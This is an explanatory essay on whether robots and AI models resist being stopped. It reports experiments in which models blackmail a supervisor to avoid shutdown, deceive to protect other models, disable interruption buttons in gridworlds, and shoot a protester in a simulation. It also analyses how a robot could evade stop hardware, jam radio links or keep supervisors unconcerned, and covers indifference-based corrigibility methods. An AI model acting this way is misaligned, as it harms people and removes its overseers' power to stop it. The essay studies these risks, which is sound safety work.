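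In the arithmetic task and the robot-dog trials, the shutdown had already been set in motion when the model could respond. In an experiment that Anthropic described in 2025, a model could act earlier, by pressuring the person deciding whether to shut it down. According to Thorstad, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

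This is much closer to what a robot could do before anyone touches its button. The model predicted a shutdown from indirect evidence, then tried to make the supervisor less likely to go through with it. It needed only the ability to send a message. The scenario was artificial, with a compromising secret placed where the model would find it. It therefore shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often one would get such an opportunity in real use.

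Models have also used deception to try to prevent people from shutting down other models, according to research reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In a fleet of robots, the robot nearest the stop button could similarly try to protect a different robot that someone wants to stop. The finding comes from software, however, and robots would still need some way to interfere with one another's controls.

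### Language models and the off-switch test

Gridworlds built for reinforcement learners can also provide a simple test of whether language models act before an interruption. Gallego (2026) described a version of the off-switch test in words and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan a route, as reported in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. The direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, but crosses a tile that freezes the robot half the time. A 12-step route scores 38 and passes over a button that disables the tile.

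Sonnet took the longer route and disabled the interruption when given a generic instruction to reach the target efficiently. It did the same when Gallego asked it to reason step by step, and when it could reflect on its scores from earlier runs.

The rule for the hospital robot's detour gives the same answer. A frozen robot never reaches the goal, so the direct route scores 42 half the time and nothing or less the other half, for an average of at most 21. Going to the button first loses 4 points but guarantees the other 38, at least 17 more than the direct route's average. Under the generic instruction, Sonnet had no record of earlier runs, so it planned the detour from a description of the grid and its rules rather than learning it by trial and error.

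This is a clearer case of avoiding an interruption in advance than the robot dog, but it is less worrying. The description did not mention safety, and the interruption did not serve anyone's wishes, so a solver could reasonably treat the freezing tile as another obstacle in a puzzle.

Gallego then added a warning that appeared whenever the robot did something unsafe, such as stepping on the button. The warning gave no explanation, so the model had to work out what had triggered it. Within three rounds of three runs each, Sonnet learned to take the direct route, and it still did so when half of all harmless steps set off false warnings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was less consistent and scored poorly on this test with or without the warnings.

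The rules that models wrote for themselves included "avoid cell B: it is a dangerous hazard. Cell I is safe". Cell B was the button that disabled the interruption. The model had stopped pressing it because the rule wrongly described the button as dangerous to the robot, not because somebody might need to interrupt the robot. Such a rule keeps the model away from one button but gives it no reason to avoid another way of preventing the interruption. Thornley feared this gap in training against particular tactics.

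In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models the off-switch grid as text, listing the available actions but not explaining the goal or the symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden safety score, 41.27, which was about the highest the researchers thought possible.

On that score alone, Qwen seemed to accept interruption, but its written reasoning treated the interruption tile, marked with the letter I, as an item to collect. Qwen walked straight onto the tile, and when the environment shut it down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

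Low scores in the same test are just as easy to misread. A run lasted at most 50 steps and each step lost a point, so a model that wandered about without finding the goal would score close to GPT-4.1-mini's safety score of −45.92, even if it wasn't resisting being stopped.

In the arithmetic experiments, models may have made the opposite mistake to Qwen's, appearing to fight for survival because they misjudged which instruction took priority. In both cases, researchers could read what the model wrote as it worked. Such writing does not always accurately reflect why a model acts, but here it revealed an explanation that was not visible in the scores. A policy that turns sensor readings directly into joint movements leaves no comparable record, so experimenters have to vary the situation and watch how the robot's behavior changes.

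### Newer models and people who stand in the way

AI companies have since released newer models than those in the arithmetic experiments. The closest recent evidence from a robot concerns an obstruction rather than a stop button. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five models in charge of a simulated delivery robot and published the results on 30 November in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*. The robot's only task was to deliver a package, and it had several tools, including a gun.

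In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the entrance to the warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone.

Zador argued to Russell that attacking a person would rarely be a robot's best plan, because other people might retaliate. GPT-5.6 attacked a person anyway, though in a simulation where nobody could retaliate afterwards. Its motive is less certain than the sequence of events suggests, because in another scene it also shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. It may have been quick to use the gun against anyone aggressive, whether or not they were delaying the package.

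A protester also has no authority over the robot, so a good robot might reasonably look for a way around one. A supervisor who presses a stop button is giving an instruction that the robot should obey. Whether a model would shoot a protester therefore doesn't show whether it would stop for its supervisor or take the service corridor.

Models' statements about being retired are even weaker evidence. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that newer models express much less aversion to retirement than older ones, especially older versions of Claude. Starlight suspects that this reflects an unhealthy adaptation. Whatever the cause, retirement is a company's decision to withdraw a model from service, which is different from interrupting it during a task. A model could be untroubled by retirement and still work around an interruption to finish its task.

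### Drones that fly worse after an override

Outside language models, overrides have produced behaviour that an onlooker could easily mistake for resistance. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to reach a destination while avoiding ten other moving aircraft. A supervisor sometimes took over the steering for a second or two, and the drone often flew worse after control was handed back.

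The cause was largely the drone's memory. The drone could track only the three nearest aircraft, with delays and gaps, and its information about the destination disappeared for four seconds at a time. Its policy therefore kept a running summary of past events, updated ten times a second. A policy without this memory succeeded only about 10 percent of the time with just three other aircraft around. During an override, the drone kept updating its summary while someone else chose the manoeuvres, and the summary became a poorer guide to what to do next.

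The researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with the override and once without, to separate the effect of the override from bad luck. In about 23 percent of the pairs, only the interrupted drone failed to reach its destination. In about 15 percent, only the interrupted drone collided with something, after it had regained control. These figures leave out collisions during the override or within 1.5 seconds after it ended, which could have been the supervisor's fault.

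The researchers then copied the memory from an interrupted drone into its twin, which nobody had taken over, without changing the twin's position or what it could currently detect. The rate of later collisions rose by 4.6 percent. The altered flight path accounted for part of the harm in ordinary interrupted flights, but the altered memory could cause collisions without it.

One long override did more damage than several short ones. When the supervisor took over once for two seconds, 48 percent of the pairs lost a flight that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about 30 percent for four half-second overrides. Wiping the policy's memory at the handover made the results worse because it also erased useful information. The best remedy was to give the policy a signal when someone else was steering and train it to use that signal. The strongest version reduced collisions after the override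 by 74 percent and lost flights by 69 percent, without making uninterrupted flights worse.

The drone had no chance to learn to avoid its supervisor. During training, the overrides started at random times, so premise 2 was false and nothing the drone did could have made them less frequent. Some later tests used a supervisor that stepped in when another aircraft came within two metres, but the policies had finished learning by then. The drone flew badly because of a failure of memory, and the study did not test for a motive.

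Conrad and colleagues did, however, show how to look for one kind of anticipation. They trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to read facts about the flight from the drone's memory. The probe could predict the distance to the nearest aircraft one second and three seconds ahead, with scores of 0.70 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training had rewarded the drone for flying safely, and its memory had come to contain information about where other aircraft would be.

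An experimenter could use a probe in the same way to test whether a robot's memory predicts that someone will press the button in the next three seconds. A successful probe would show that the memory holds this information, but not that the robot acts on it. To find out, the experimenter would have to alter that part of the memory, or move the supervisor, and see whether the robot changed its route.

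### What a vision-language-action model could anticipate

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, are harder to judge. They build on networks trained on huge numbers of pictures and captions, so such a model may well recognise an emergency stop button or a person reaching for it. To avoid being stopped, it would also need a tendency to move differently because of what it had recognised.

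Learning from demonstrations gives a robot's model little incentive to avoid being stopped, because without a reward for finishing, a stop does not lower any score the model is trained to raise. The model could still copy avoidance by accident. If the people giving the demonstrations tended to steer the robot away from a supervisor's desk because the floor there was crowded, the model might do the same and so keep away from the stop button on the desk.

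Many of these models also output only a brief stretch of movement, often about a second, before observing the scene again. The hospital robot gained from its detour only when it had more than about six deliveries ahead of it, and nothing in one second of arm or wheel movement represents six deliveries. But a habit can affect each of those movements without any planning, as the gridworld learners showed.

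This could change if a developer continued the training with rewards. A model that lost points whenever a person intervened would have the same incentive as the robots in *RLIF*, and its ability to recognise people and buttons would give it more ways to respond. This could also change if a general language model chose the tasks and the vision-language-action model carried them out. The language model could choose the quiet corridor, and the other model would only have to drive the robot there.

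Some recent experiments on robot arms measured whether AI systems refuse hazardous tasks, rather than how they respond to being stopped. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which researchers asked three AI systems controlling pairs of real robot arms to carry out five hazardous tasks. The systems were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a model made for robot control. They explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one system on one task.

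If anything, the result suggests that these systems did what they were told. It is not evidence of resistance, because a robot that obeys dangerous orders might also obey an order to stop. But it is a reason not to assume that restraint carries over between tasks, since the system that refused one task 20 times refused the other four at most twice in total.

### When no resistance means something

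The RoboHarm trials did not measure how the arms responded to a stop button, so the absence of reported resistance there is not reassuring. The o4-mini runs with clarified prompts are more informative, because the model had a way to interfere, an unfinished task that gave it a reason to, and a warning that the shutdown was coming. It resisted in none of 100 runs, which is evidence that the clarified instructions worked.

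The more trials a robot completes without resisting, the stronger the evidence that it rarely resists. If it resists with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no resistance in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance stays above one in twenty until p reaches roughly 3/n.

| Trials with no case | Highest rate still plausible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Astra 6.2 not shooting the protester |
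| 100 | About 3% | o4-mini not resisting with clarified prompts |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | |
| 100,000 | About 0.003% | |

The failure rate in the last row is roughly that of a fixed arm's stop circuit checked once a year. Demonstrating that rate would take about as many trials as Schlatter and colleagues ran on all thirteen models together, with no failures. The trials would also have to resemble the robot's real work, because the same models behaved very differently after small changes to a prompt.

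To test the hospital robot usefully, experimenters would need to give it a corridor where it could avoid the staff, enough remaining deliveries to make the detour worthwhile, and either experience of being stopped or the ability to predict it. They would then have to record where it went on ordinary shifts, including the many when nobody reached for the button.

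## Can better stopping hardware close the gap?

Better stopping hardware can often close the gap for a particular robot in a particular building. The stop only has to be hard enough to avoid that the robot loses more by trying than it gains, and hardware can achieve this without changing what the robot pursues.

The hospital robot took the service corridor because that cut its chance of a stop from 10 percent to 2 percent. With 20 deliveries ahead, it could expect to make 19.11 by the corridor and 18 by the usual route. Suppose the hospital gives its porters portable stop buttons and installs a camera in the corridor, raising the chance of a stop there to 8 percent. The robot can then expect only 0.92 × 19.5 = 17.94 deliveries by the corridor, so it takes the usual route among the staff. It still counts only deliveries and is still not indifferent to a stop.

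The amount of hardware needed depends on how many deliveries the robot has left. With more than 23, the robot again does better by taking the corridor. With 100, the hospital would have to bring the chance of a stop in the corridor to within about half a percentage point of the chance on the usual route to remove that advantage.

### What safety engineers can add

A safety engineer would combine several measures, so that a robot that gets around one still faces another. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports, for example, that by its third generation the humanoid Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, and that the company then added an external safety system.

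| Measure | Route it closes | Main cost | What the robot could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| More buttons on the walls | Blocking the only button | Wiring and accidental presses | Work far from all of them |
| Buttons on the robot's body | Blocking or leaving the wall buttons | People must approach a moving machine | Keep its distance from people |
| Portable buttons | Blocking a button, or staying out of a person's reach | Charging, and gaps in radio coverage | Drive out of radio range |
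| A stop circuit that software cannot change | Altering the shutdown program | Space, money and power | Anything that prevents the press |
| Walls, cages and narrow doorways | Leaving the supervised area | Work the robot cannot reach | Block a button or mislead people inside the area |
| Loss-of-signal stop | Driving out of range or jamming the radio | False stops where reception is poor | Keep the permission signal going |
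| Permission that expires | Carrying on after people stop paying attention | Staff time and interrupted jobs | Get the permission renewed |

The independent stop circuit is the most solid of these. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracked rescue robot with stop buttons on its arm. Wires run from the buttons to the switches that power the motors, so a press works even if the microcontroller that normally operates those switches has crashed. Software can't change this wiring the way the language model in the robot dog could edit its shutdown code.

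*AutoRally: An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) explains that its research car has no true emergency stop, a circuit that cuts power to the motors, because of the size, cost and power requirements. Instead, a radio-controlled relay on each car can cut its throttle signal, and a separate remote box stops the autonomous driving of every car at once.

The button's position also matters because a person has to reach it. The Origin One, a mobile robot, has two buttons on top, according to Avular's *Emergency stop controller*. Another robot, the RBQ, has one on its rear, and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground. The rear is the safer end to approach if the robot is walking forwards, but a person has to catch up with the robot to press the button.

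A portable button avoids that problem, but it needs a radio connection wherever its owner goes. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for factories with several wireless cells and tested on a bench that imitated movement between them. With good or moderate reception, the switch was usually disconnected for a little over half a second as it changed cells, but the slowest changes took about 2.6 seconds. The designer has to decide whether the machines halt while the switch is disconnected, which means a worker can stop production by walking across the factory, or keep running, which delays the response to a press made during that time. Beuster and colleagues suggest fitting the switch with two radios for demanding uses.

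### A robot that a bystander can disable

Satyress, a Californian start-up, published instructions for disabling its rescue robot, Threehalves, by force. Threehalves has four legs, a human-shaped upper body and attachments for tools such as a chainsaw. It is just under seven feet tall and weighs 240 pounds (109 kg). According to The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*, pins lock every joint if the air reservoirs in the robot's chest and on its back lose pressure. A bystander could release the pressure with a knife or a gun. The robot also has an ordinary stop button on its stomach.

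A company representative told The Debrief that no one can guarantee control software will never go wrong, and that the reservoirs let someone lock the brakes from a distance. The design does not depend on a radio link or the software. Locked joints also hold their position without power, which might keep a legged robot standing if its feet were well placed when the joints locked. But the stomach button is within reach of the chainsaw, and few bystanders carry a gun to shoot the reservoirs. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) adds that firing at a malfunctioning robot would not automatically be legal.

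Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* reports that the robot cannot turn around in a standard hallway and that its horns are too wide for a standard door. But the company told The Debrief that the current horns only slow the robot down in doorways, and that larger ones would keep it out.

Threehalves does not work yet, and Satyress expects a commercial version to take more than two years. The company also plans to give the robot very little autonomy. A human operator within sight of the robot will steer it, so no learned policy will choose where it goes. If a learned policy did, the robot could work behind a wall or a stand of trees, where nobody had a clear shot.

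### Who keeps the permission signal alive?

A robot can keep running if a stop command never reaches it. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) reports that in early tests, a robot went out of range just before it would have received the command, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last message it had. The researchers made idle motors the default, so that the robot moves only while an operator holds a button.

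With a loss-of-signal stop, the robot can no longer avoid shutdown by entering a hospital basement without reception, because going there ends its deliveries. Jamming the radio has the same result. The robot now does best by staying where a stop command can reach it, which is what the staff want. But it cannot deliver to the basement until someone improves the reception.

However, every further delivery now depends on the permission signal, so the robot also gains from anything that keeps the signal coming. It now has an incentive to influence whoever or whatever sends the permission, rather than to interfere with the radio link.

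Athena's sender is a handheld device that transmits over three radio links. The robot cuts power to its motors if it receives no signal for 300 milliseconds, during which it can travel 45 centimetres at top speed. But the device keeps transmitting until someone presses its button, even if its owner has fallen asleep. It therefore protects against a broken link but doesn't make anyone more likely to notice danger. The robot gains as much by keeping its supervisor unconcerned as it would with an ordinary stop button.

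Other designs require continuous effort from a person. *OpenPodcar* (2022) describes a self-driving research vehicle with a handle that an experimenter must keep pressed for the power to stay on. If the experimenter walks away, the vehicle stops. This protects against inattention much better, provided that only an alert person can keep the handle pressed.

Train safety pedals show how easily that condition fails. Before a train crashed near Waterfall in New South Wales, consultants had warned that an unconscious driver's leg could hold down the pedal meant to detect incapacity, the World Socialist Web Site (2004) reported. They recommended a second device requiring the driver to press a button periodically, but management did not act on the advice. Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* reports that the investigation found the driver had become incapacitated at the controls,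 most likely because of a heart condition.

People also disable these devices on purpose. Britain's rail accident investigator found that a track trolley ran away downhill after its operator deliberately disabled the fail-safe brake, which was tiring to use (RAIB, 2025). Neither the train nor the trolley had goals that a disabled device could serve. A robot that benefits from a permanently held switch may not need to do anything either, if its staff are tired enough to tape the switch down.

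A held switch also leaves the robot able to influence the person holding it. Nao's plea slowed people down when they went to switch it off, and a similar plea could make someone slower to let go of the switch.

The sender can also be a program. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, Spot, a four-legged robot, can require one or more programs on other computers to keep checking in. Spot sends a number, and the program must return it with every bit flipped. The exchange confirms that the link and the program are working, but not that anyone is watching. An AI system that plans Spot's tasks could keep the check-ins going itself if it runs on the same computer as the check-in program.

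Beuster and colleagues use encryption and authentication so that a program without the right key cannot forge a permission message. This closes a serious gap as long as the key stays off any computer the robot's planner can use. But a device can still send an authentic message regardless of what its owner believes about the robot.

### Timers and hidden stops

A timer halts the robot unless someone renews its permission. Suppose the staff must reapprove the hospital robot after every six deliveries. If the robot counted only the next six deliveries, it would stay on its usual route. But if it assumes a 50 percent chance of renewal each time, it expects 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 deliveries in all, and it takes the corridor. With a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, it expects 60 deliveries.

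The timer limits how long the robot can run unsupervised, but not how far ahead it can plan. It also makes each renewal of the robot's permission to run valuable to the robot. The robot gains from doing good work before the check, but it gains equally from hiding mistakes until the check is over, or from being halfway through an urgent delivery when its permission runs out. A battery is the same kind of timer, and the robot renews it by reaching its charger.

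Designers often add a grace period so that a brief loss of contact does not halt the machine. In an example for Spot in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the event after 10 seconds without contact, starts an automatic return after 15, shuts off motor power after 25, and turns itself off after 60. A robot returning at one metre per second would travel ten metres before losing motor power. Client programs can remove these rules at any time, and Spot can operate without any, so the timer constrains a task planner only if the planner lacks permission to remove it.

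Hiding a stop device is meant to keep the robot from knowing enough to avoid it. This does little against a habit learned in training, because the robot can follow the habit without detecting a button. Hiding the device works better if nobody uses it while the robot is learning, as Riedl and Harrison's gridworld test suggests. Staff can still test the device while the learning program and its record-keeping are switched off.

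Even if the stop is hidden, a robot that can reason about people may infer that they have some way to stop it. It does not need to find the device if it can prevent them from wanting to use it, so hiding the stop shifts the robot's incentive towards influencing people's decisions. Hiding it also makes it less useful in an emergency, because a visitor who sees the robot heading for a patient cannot press a button that nobody has pointed out.

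### False stops

Every measure that stops a robot more readily will sometimes stop it for no good reason. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop* lists several events that trigger a stop on one of its robots but need not be critical, including someone stepping too close while the robot is standing still and the wireless stop losing its connection. Staff then have to reset the robot by hand. They also have to check the navigation program, because the robot may still have its old destination and set off at once.

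The stop itself can do damage. Spot drops if its motors suddenly lose power, according to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, and Avular warns that a hard stop could tip over an Origin One carrying a top-heavy load.

The faster a loss-of-signal stop reacts, the more often it stops the robot falsely. Suppose a link carries 20 messages a second and loses one in 20 at random. A robot that halts after six missing messages in a row, or 300 milliseconds, will stop falsely about once in 39 days of continuous running. If it halts after three, it reacts in half the time but stops falsely about every seven minutes. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, so the longer setting would cause false stops more often than this, which is one reason to use several links, as Athena does. Ding and colleagues have yet to measure how often their humanoid's safety system stops it needlessly.

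False stops can also give the robot more reason to avoid supervision. Suppose new sensors on the usual route, where hospital staff work, double the robot's chance of being stopped there to 20 percent, while the chance in the service corridor stays at 2 percent. The robot now gains by taking the corridor when it has only three deliveries ahead, rather than seven. This assumes, as in the original example, that a stop ends the robot's deliveries. If someone restarts it within a minute, it loses much less. Still, adding equipment only where people already supervise the robot can backfire, while adding it in the quiet corridor helps.

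### When three devices fail together

Redundancy can greatly reduce the chance that every stopping device fails at once, provided their faults are unrelated. Suppose the hospital has wall buttons, portable buttons and a remote monitoring desk, and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time. All three are then unavailable together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. For N devices that each fail with probability p, the probability is pᴺ. However, Iddir (2015), in *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function*, cautions that a single cause can also make redundant equipment fail simultaneously.

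Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. The nuclear industry led the work on it, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first modelling guideline to a US reactor safety study of 1975. A widely used model describes the problem with one number, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. In its simplest form, such a cause disables the whole group, so the chance that all three devices are unavailable is

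βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With β at 5 percent, the result is about one in 2,000, 500 times the figure for independent faults. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so a fourth device of the same kind would hardly help.

Field data suggest that β is often higher than engineers have assumed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values of 11 to 20 percent for equipment such as valves and detectors, where an industry handbook had given 5 to 7 percent. Those values describe groups of similar components. Three different kinds of stopping device should share fewer faults than three of the same kind.

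A robot's behaviour can remove that advantage. Suppose the hospital robot goes into the basement on 10 of every 1,000 trips, and the basement has no wall buttons, wireless reception or cameras. Each device is still unavailable on only 1 percent of trips, but all three are unavailable on the same trips.

The problem is worse if trips to the basement are more likely to become dangerous. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 trips become dangerous, including all 10 basement trips. All three devices would then be unavailable on half of the dangerous trips, though a maintenance log would still show each of them as 99 percent available.

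| Assumption about the three devices | Chance that none is available when someone needs it |
|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Shared causes, β = 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Shared causes, β = 20% | 1 in 500 |
| All unavailable on the same trips, danger equally likely anywhere | 1 in 100 |
| All unavailable on the same trips, half the dangerous trips among them | 1 in 2 |

Training can shape a robot's behaviour around interventions, and that behaviour, unlike corrosion or a flat battery, can make the stopping devices unavailable just when a supervisor needs them. A β estimated from past equipment failures is therefore a poor guide to this risk. Retraining the robot could also change β suddenly, without any change to the equipment.

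It is therefore more useful to list the ways the robot could avoid a stop, and check which devices would still work against each, than to count devices. More wall buttons upstairs don't help if the robot goes into the basement, but a loss-of-signal stop halts it as it enters. The hardest behaviour to cover is preventing people from realising that anything is wrong, because every device that relies on a person to act then fails. Automatic sensors can still stop the robot in some of these cases, but only for dangers they can detect and only where they are installed.

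### When hardware is enough

Better stopping hardware is enough if the robot cannot affect who can press the button, whether the press takes effect, or what people see before deciding. Two equally dangerous courses of action then carry the same chance of a stop, so the robot cannot reduce stops by choosing one over the other, though it can still reduce them by working more safely. Premise 2 of the five-premise argument is then false, and whether people can stop the robot no longer depends on its motivation.

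A fixed arm in a cage comes close to closing the gap. The buttons are outside the cage and connected by wire, and the arm cannot follow anyone, block the way to the buttons or leave. The weakest point is what people can see, because an arm under a learned policy could still turn so that its body hid a damaged part from the camera. A second camera on the other side would prevent most of this.

A walking robot can work under similar limits. The Siemens humanoid handles small cubes in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres, with a conveyor along most of the edge and a light curtain across the open side. If the robot or a person crosses the curtain, the robot receives a stop command. This setup rules out long detours, but stopping still depends on the robot's own walking policy.

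Confining the robot also takes space. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second while the robot walks towards them at one metre per second, the gap between them closes by almost 2.9 metres during the 1.1 seconds the stop can take, which is nearly the length of the whole cell. Ding and colleagues address this by limiting the robot's speed and the points it walks between, but these restrictions are only as reliable as the software that applies them.

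The hospital robot meets none of the three conditions. By choosing a corridor, it chooses which staff are nearby, how far they are from a button and what they can observe. The hospital could put sensors in every corridor, improve the reception in the basement and lock the doors to unsupervised areas, and at some point the detour would no longer be worth taking. But the hospital would have to repeat the analysis whenever the robot gained a new ability, such as calling a lift or talking to the nurses.

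## Does making the robot indifferent to the button solve the problem?

Making the robot indifferent to the button removes its motive to avoid being stopped. An indifferent robot won't take a detour to keep staff from stopping it, even after it learns to call a lift or talk to nurses. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, and it may accidentally interfere with a stop. It is also unclear whether anyone can reliably train a robot to be indifferent.

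### Crediting the robot for lost deliveries

For the AI wired to explosives, Armstrong proposed leaving its motivations alone and changing only how it values the explosion. The AI would receive a credit for whatever the event had taken from it. If u is its original score, its new score after a press is

v = u − U(press) + U(no press)

U(press) and U(no press) are the scores the AI expects with and without a press, given everything that has happened up to that moment. If nobody presses the button, v equals u. After a press, u and U(press) cancel on average, so the AI expects U(no press) whether or not the button is pressed.

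On its usual route, the hospital robot expects 20 deliveries if nobody stops it and none if someone does, so the credit is 20. On the service corridor, the credit is 19.5. The expected scores become:

Usual route: 0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 20 = 20

Service corridor: 0.98 × 19.5 + 0.02 × 19.5 = 19.5

The credit turns the corridor's advantage of 1.11 deliveries into a disadvantage of half a delivery, the amount lost to the detour. The chance of a stop no longer affects the comparison, so the robot won't give up even a hundredth of a delivery to lower that chance.

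The same correction works for any utility function u, so the designer does not have to understand the AI's goals. Armstrong had in mind goals too complicated for people to follow. He did not expect the correction to make the AI behave well. The AI could still turn against people, but it would have no reason to seize the explosives first, because that would complicate its plan for no gain.

### A broken button stays broken

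Suppose a contact fails in one of the wall buttons, and the robot could repair or report it. A working button makes a stop more likely, but that no longer matters to the robot. It expects to make 20 deliveries if it ignores the fault and 19.5 if it deals with it, so it ignores the fault. Likewise, if it has parked in front of a button because the charger is there, it has no reason to take the time to move out of the way.

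In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked for more than indifference to the button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. Such an agent does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports the fault to them. It also preserves their ability to shut it down as it builds new systems. They turned these ideas into five formal requirements for an agent with a shutdown button.

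| Requirement | Does the compensated hospital robot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Yes, if it is still able to |
| Have no incentive to prevent a press | Mostly, though it may block a press that would follow good news |
| Have no incentive to cause a press | Mostly, though it may arrange a press to follow bad news |
| Build only helpers that also obey a stop | No |
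| Otherwise pursue its normal goal | Yes, but it plans as if nobody will press |

Soares and colleagues treat the button as a toy model and do not expect to install one in a real agent, but their example of the fourth failure involves physical machines. An agent starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient.

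An obvious remedy is to punish the robot for shutting down badly, but the credit cancels the punishment. Suppose the stairs save the hospital robot a tenth of a delivery, and a stop on the stairs makes it fall. The designer takes off 1,000 points for a fall during a stop. On the stairs, U(press) is now −1,000 and U(no press) is 20.1, so after a press the robot scores

−1,000 + 1,000 + 20.1 = 20.1

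The lift gives it 20, so it takes the stairs. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this credit makes the same choice no matter how small the gain or how large the damage. An indifferent robot can therefore lower the chance of a safe halt, the last factor in the chain, even though it has no incentive to avoid being stopped.

### Planning as if nobody will press

Since the credit always equals what the robot expects without a press, it can choose its actions as if no press will come. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour "effective disbelief". The robot may know that the staff switch it off at ten every night, but it will still start an hour-long job at five to ten.

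In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated the effect in a car factory run by an agent with perfect foresight. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars worth 1 point each. After six steps, people press a button, and from then on every petrol car loses 2 points. The agent can also build nine cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

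Without a credit, the agent lobbied to delay the button press, and with enough influence it put off the press for the whole 25-step run. With the credit, it did not lobby at any level of influence shown. But just before the press, it interrupted production to build an improvement to the petrol line, which it never used.

Soares and colleagues found that an agent's disbelief that its button will be pressed can also lead it to seek a press. Their agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 in runs without a press. The credit it receives for a press makes every pressed run worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

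The hospital robot could place a similar bet on the lift. Suppose the lift fails on half of all days, cutting the day's deliveries from 20 to 10. The robot then expects 15 deliveries a day. If it could arrange in advance for someone to stop it whenever the lift failed, it would expect 20, so it would give up almost five deliveries to arrange this. A robot that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to driving dangerously on days when the lift fails, so that someone presses the button.

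This failure comes from how the designer calculates the credit. In the coin example, the agent fixes the credit when it chooses its first action, before the coin lands. Holtman's agent calculates it from the state of the world at the moment of the press. If the lift had failed, the credit would be 10, so the robot would gain nothing by arranging a stop.

Armstrong tried to avoid this trouble by wiring the explosives to an event with a fixed probability, ideally a quantum measurement. An emergency stop cannot work that way, because its purpose is to let a person respond to what the robot is doing.

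### A shorter corridor with no button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the credit can also come too late. In the paper's games, a robot has a one-in-ten chance of pursuing a goal with a sign error, and in half of those cases it does 50 points' worth of damage unless someone shuts it down. A person can shut it down only in the button state. The credit equals whatever the robot would expect to gain by carrying on from there.

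If the robot loses a little by bypassing the button state, it enters that state and the person can stop it. But if bypassing the state brings a trivial gain, the faulty robot bypasses it, and no strategy then gives the person a positive outcome on average. Carey thinks such a gain is realistic, since a robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

Suppose the hospital has a new corridor that is slightly shorter than the robot's usual route but has no staff or buttons. Because the corridor is shorter, the robot expects 20.1 deliveries there, compared with a credit of 20 on its usual route. It takes the new corridor and gives no weight to the fact that nobody can stop it there.

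The designer could raise the credit on the usual route to 20.1. Both routes would then be worth the same, so the robot's goal wouldn't determine which one it took. Carey considers letting a person break such ties. But shutting down would always tie with the best alternative, so the robot would have to defer to someone at every button state, which defeats the purpose of making it autonomous.

Holtman found the same sensitivity in the factory. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it cut that step's production by 1 percent, but tampered with it when doing so raised production by 1 percent. Holtman proposes building the button so that interfering with it always uses up resources.

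Indifference and hardware help each other here. With 20 deliveries ahead, the uncompensated hospital robot would give up as many as 1.6 of them for the quieter corridor, so a barrier could deter it only by making it lose more than that. An indifferent robot leaves the button alone if tampering would make it lose any fraction of a delivery, however small.

### Holtman's repairs

Holtman also tried to make the agent look after equipment that it needs only after a press. In one simulation, a process would disable electric car production at step 10, after the button press, unless the agent gave up one car early on. The agent with the credit did not give up the car, and it ended up producing nothing after the press.

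Holtman then added a 10,000-point penalty that applied, before the button was pressed, in any state where the agent would be unable to score at least 5 points after a press. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car. Holtman proposed adding a sixth requirement to the five from Soares and colleagues, that an agent must maintain the sensors and actuators needed for a minimally successful shutdown.

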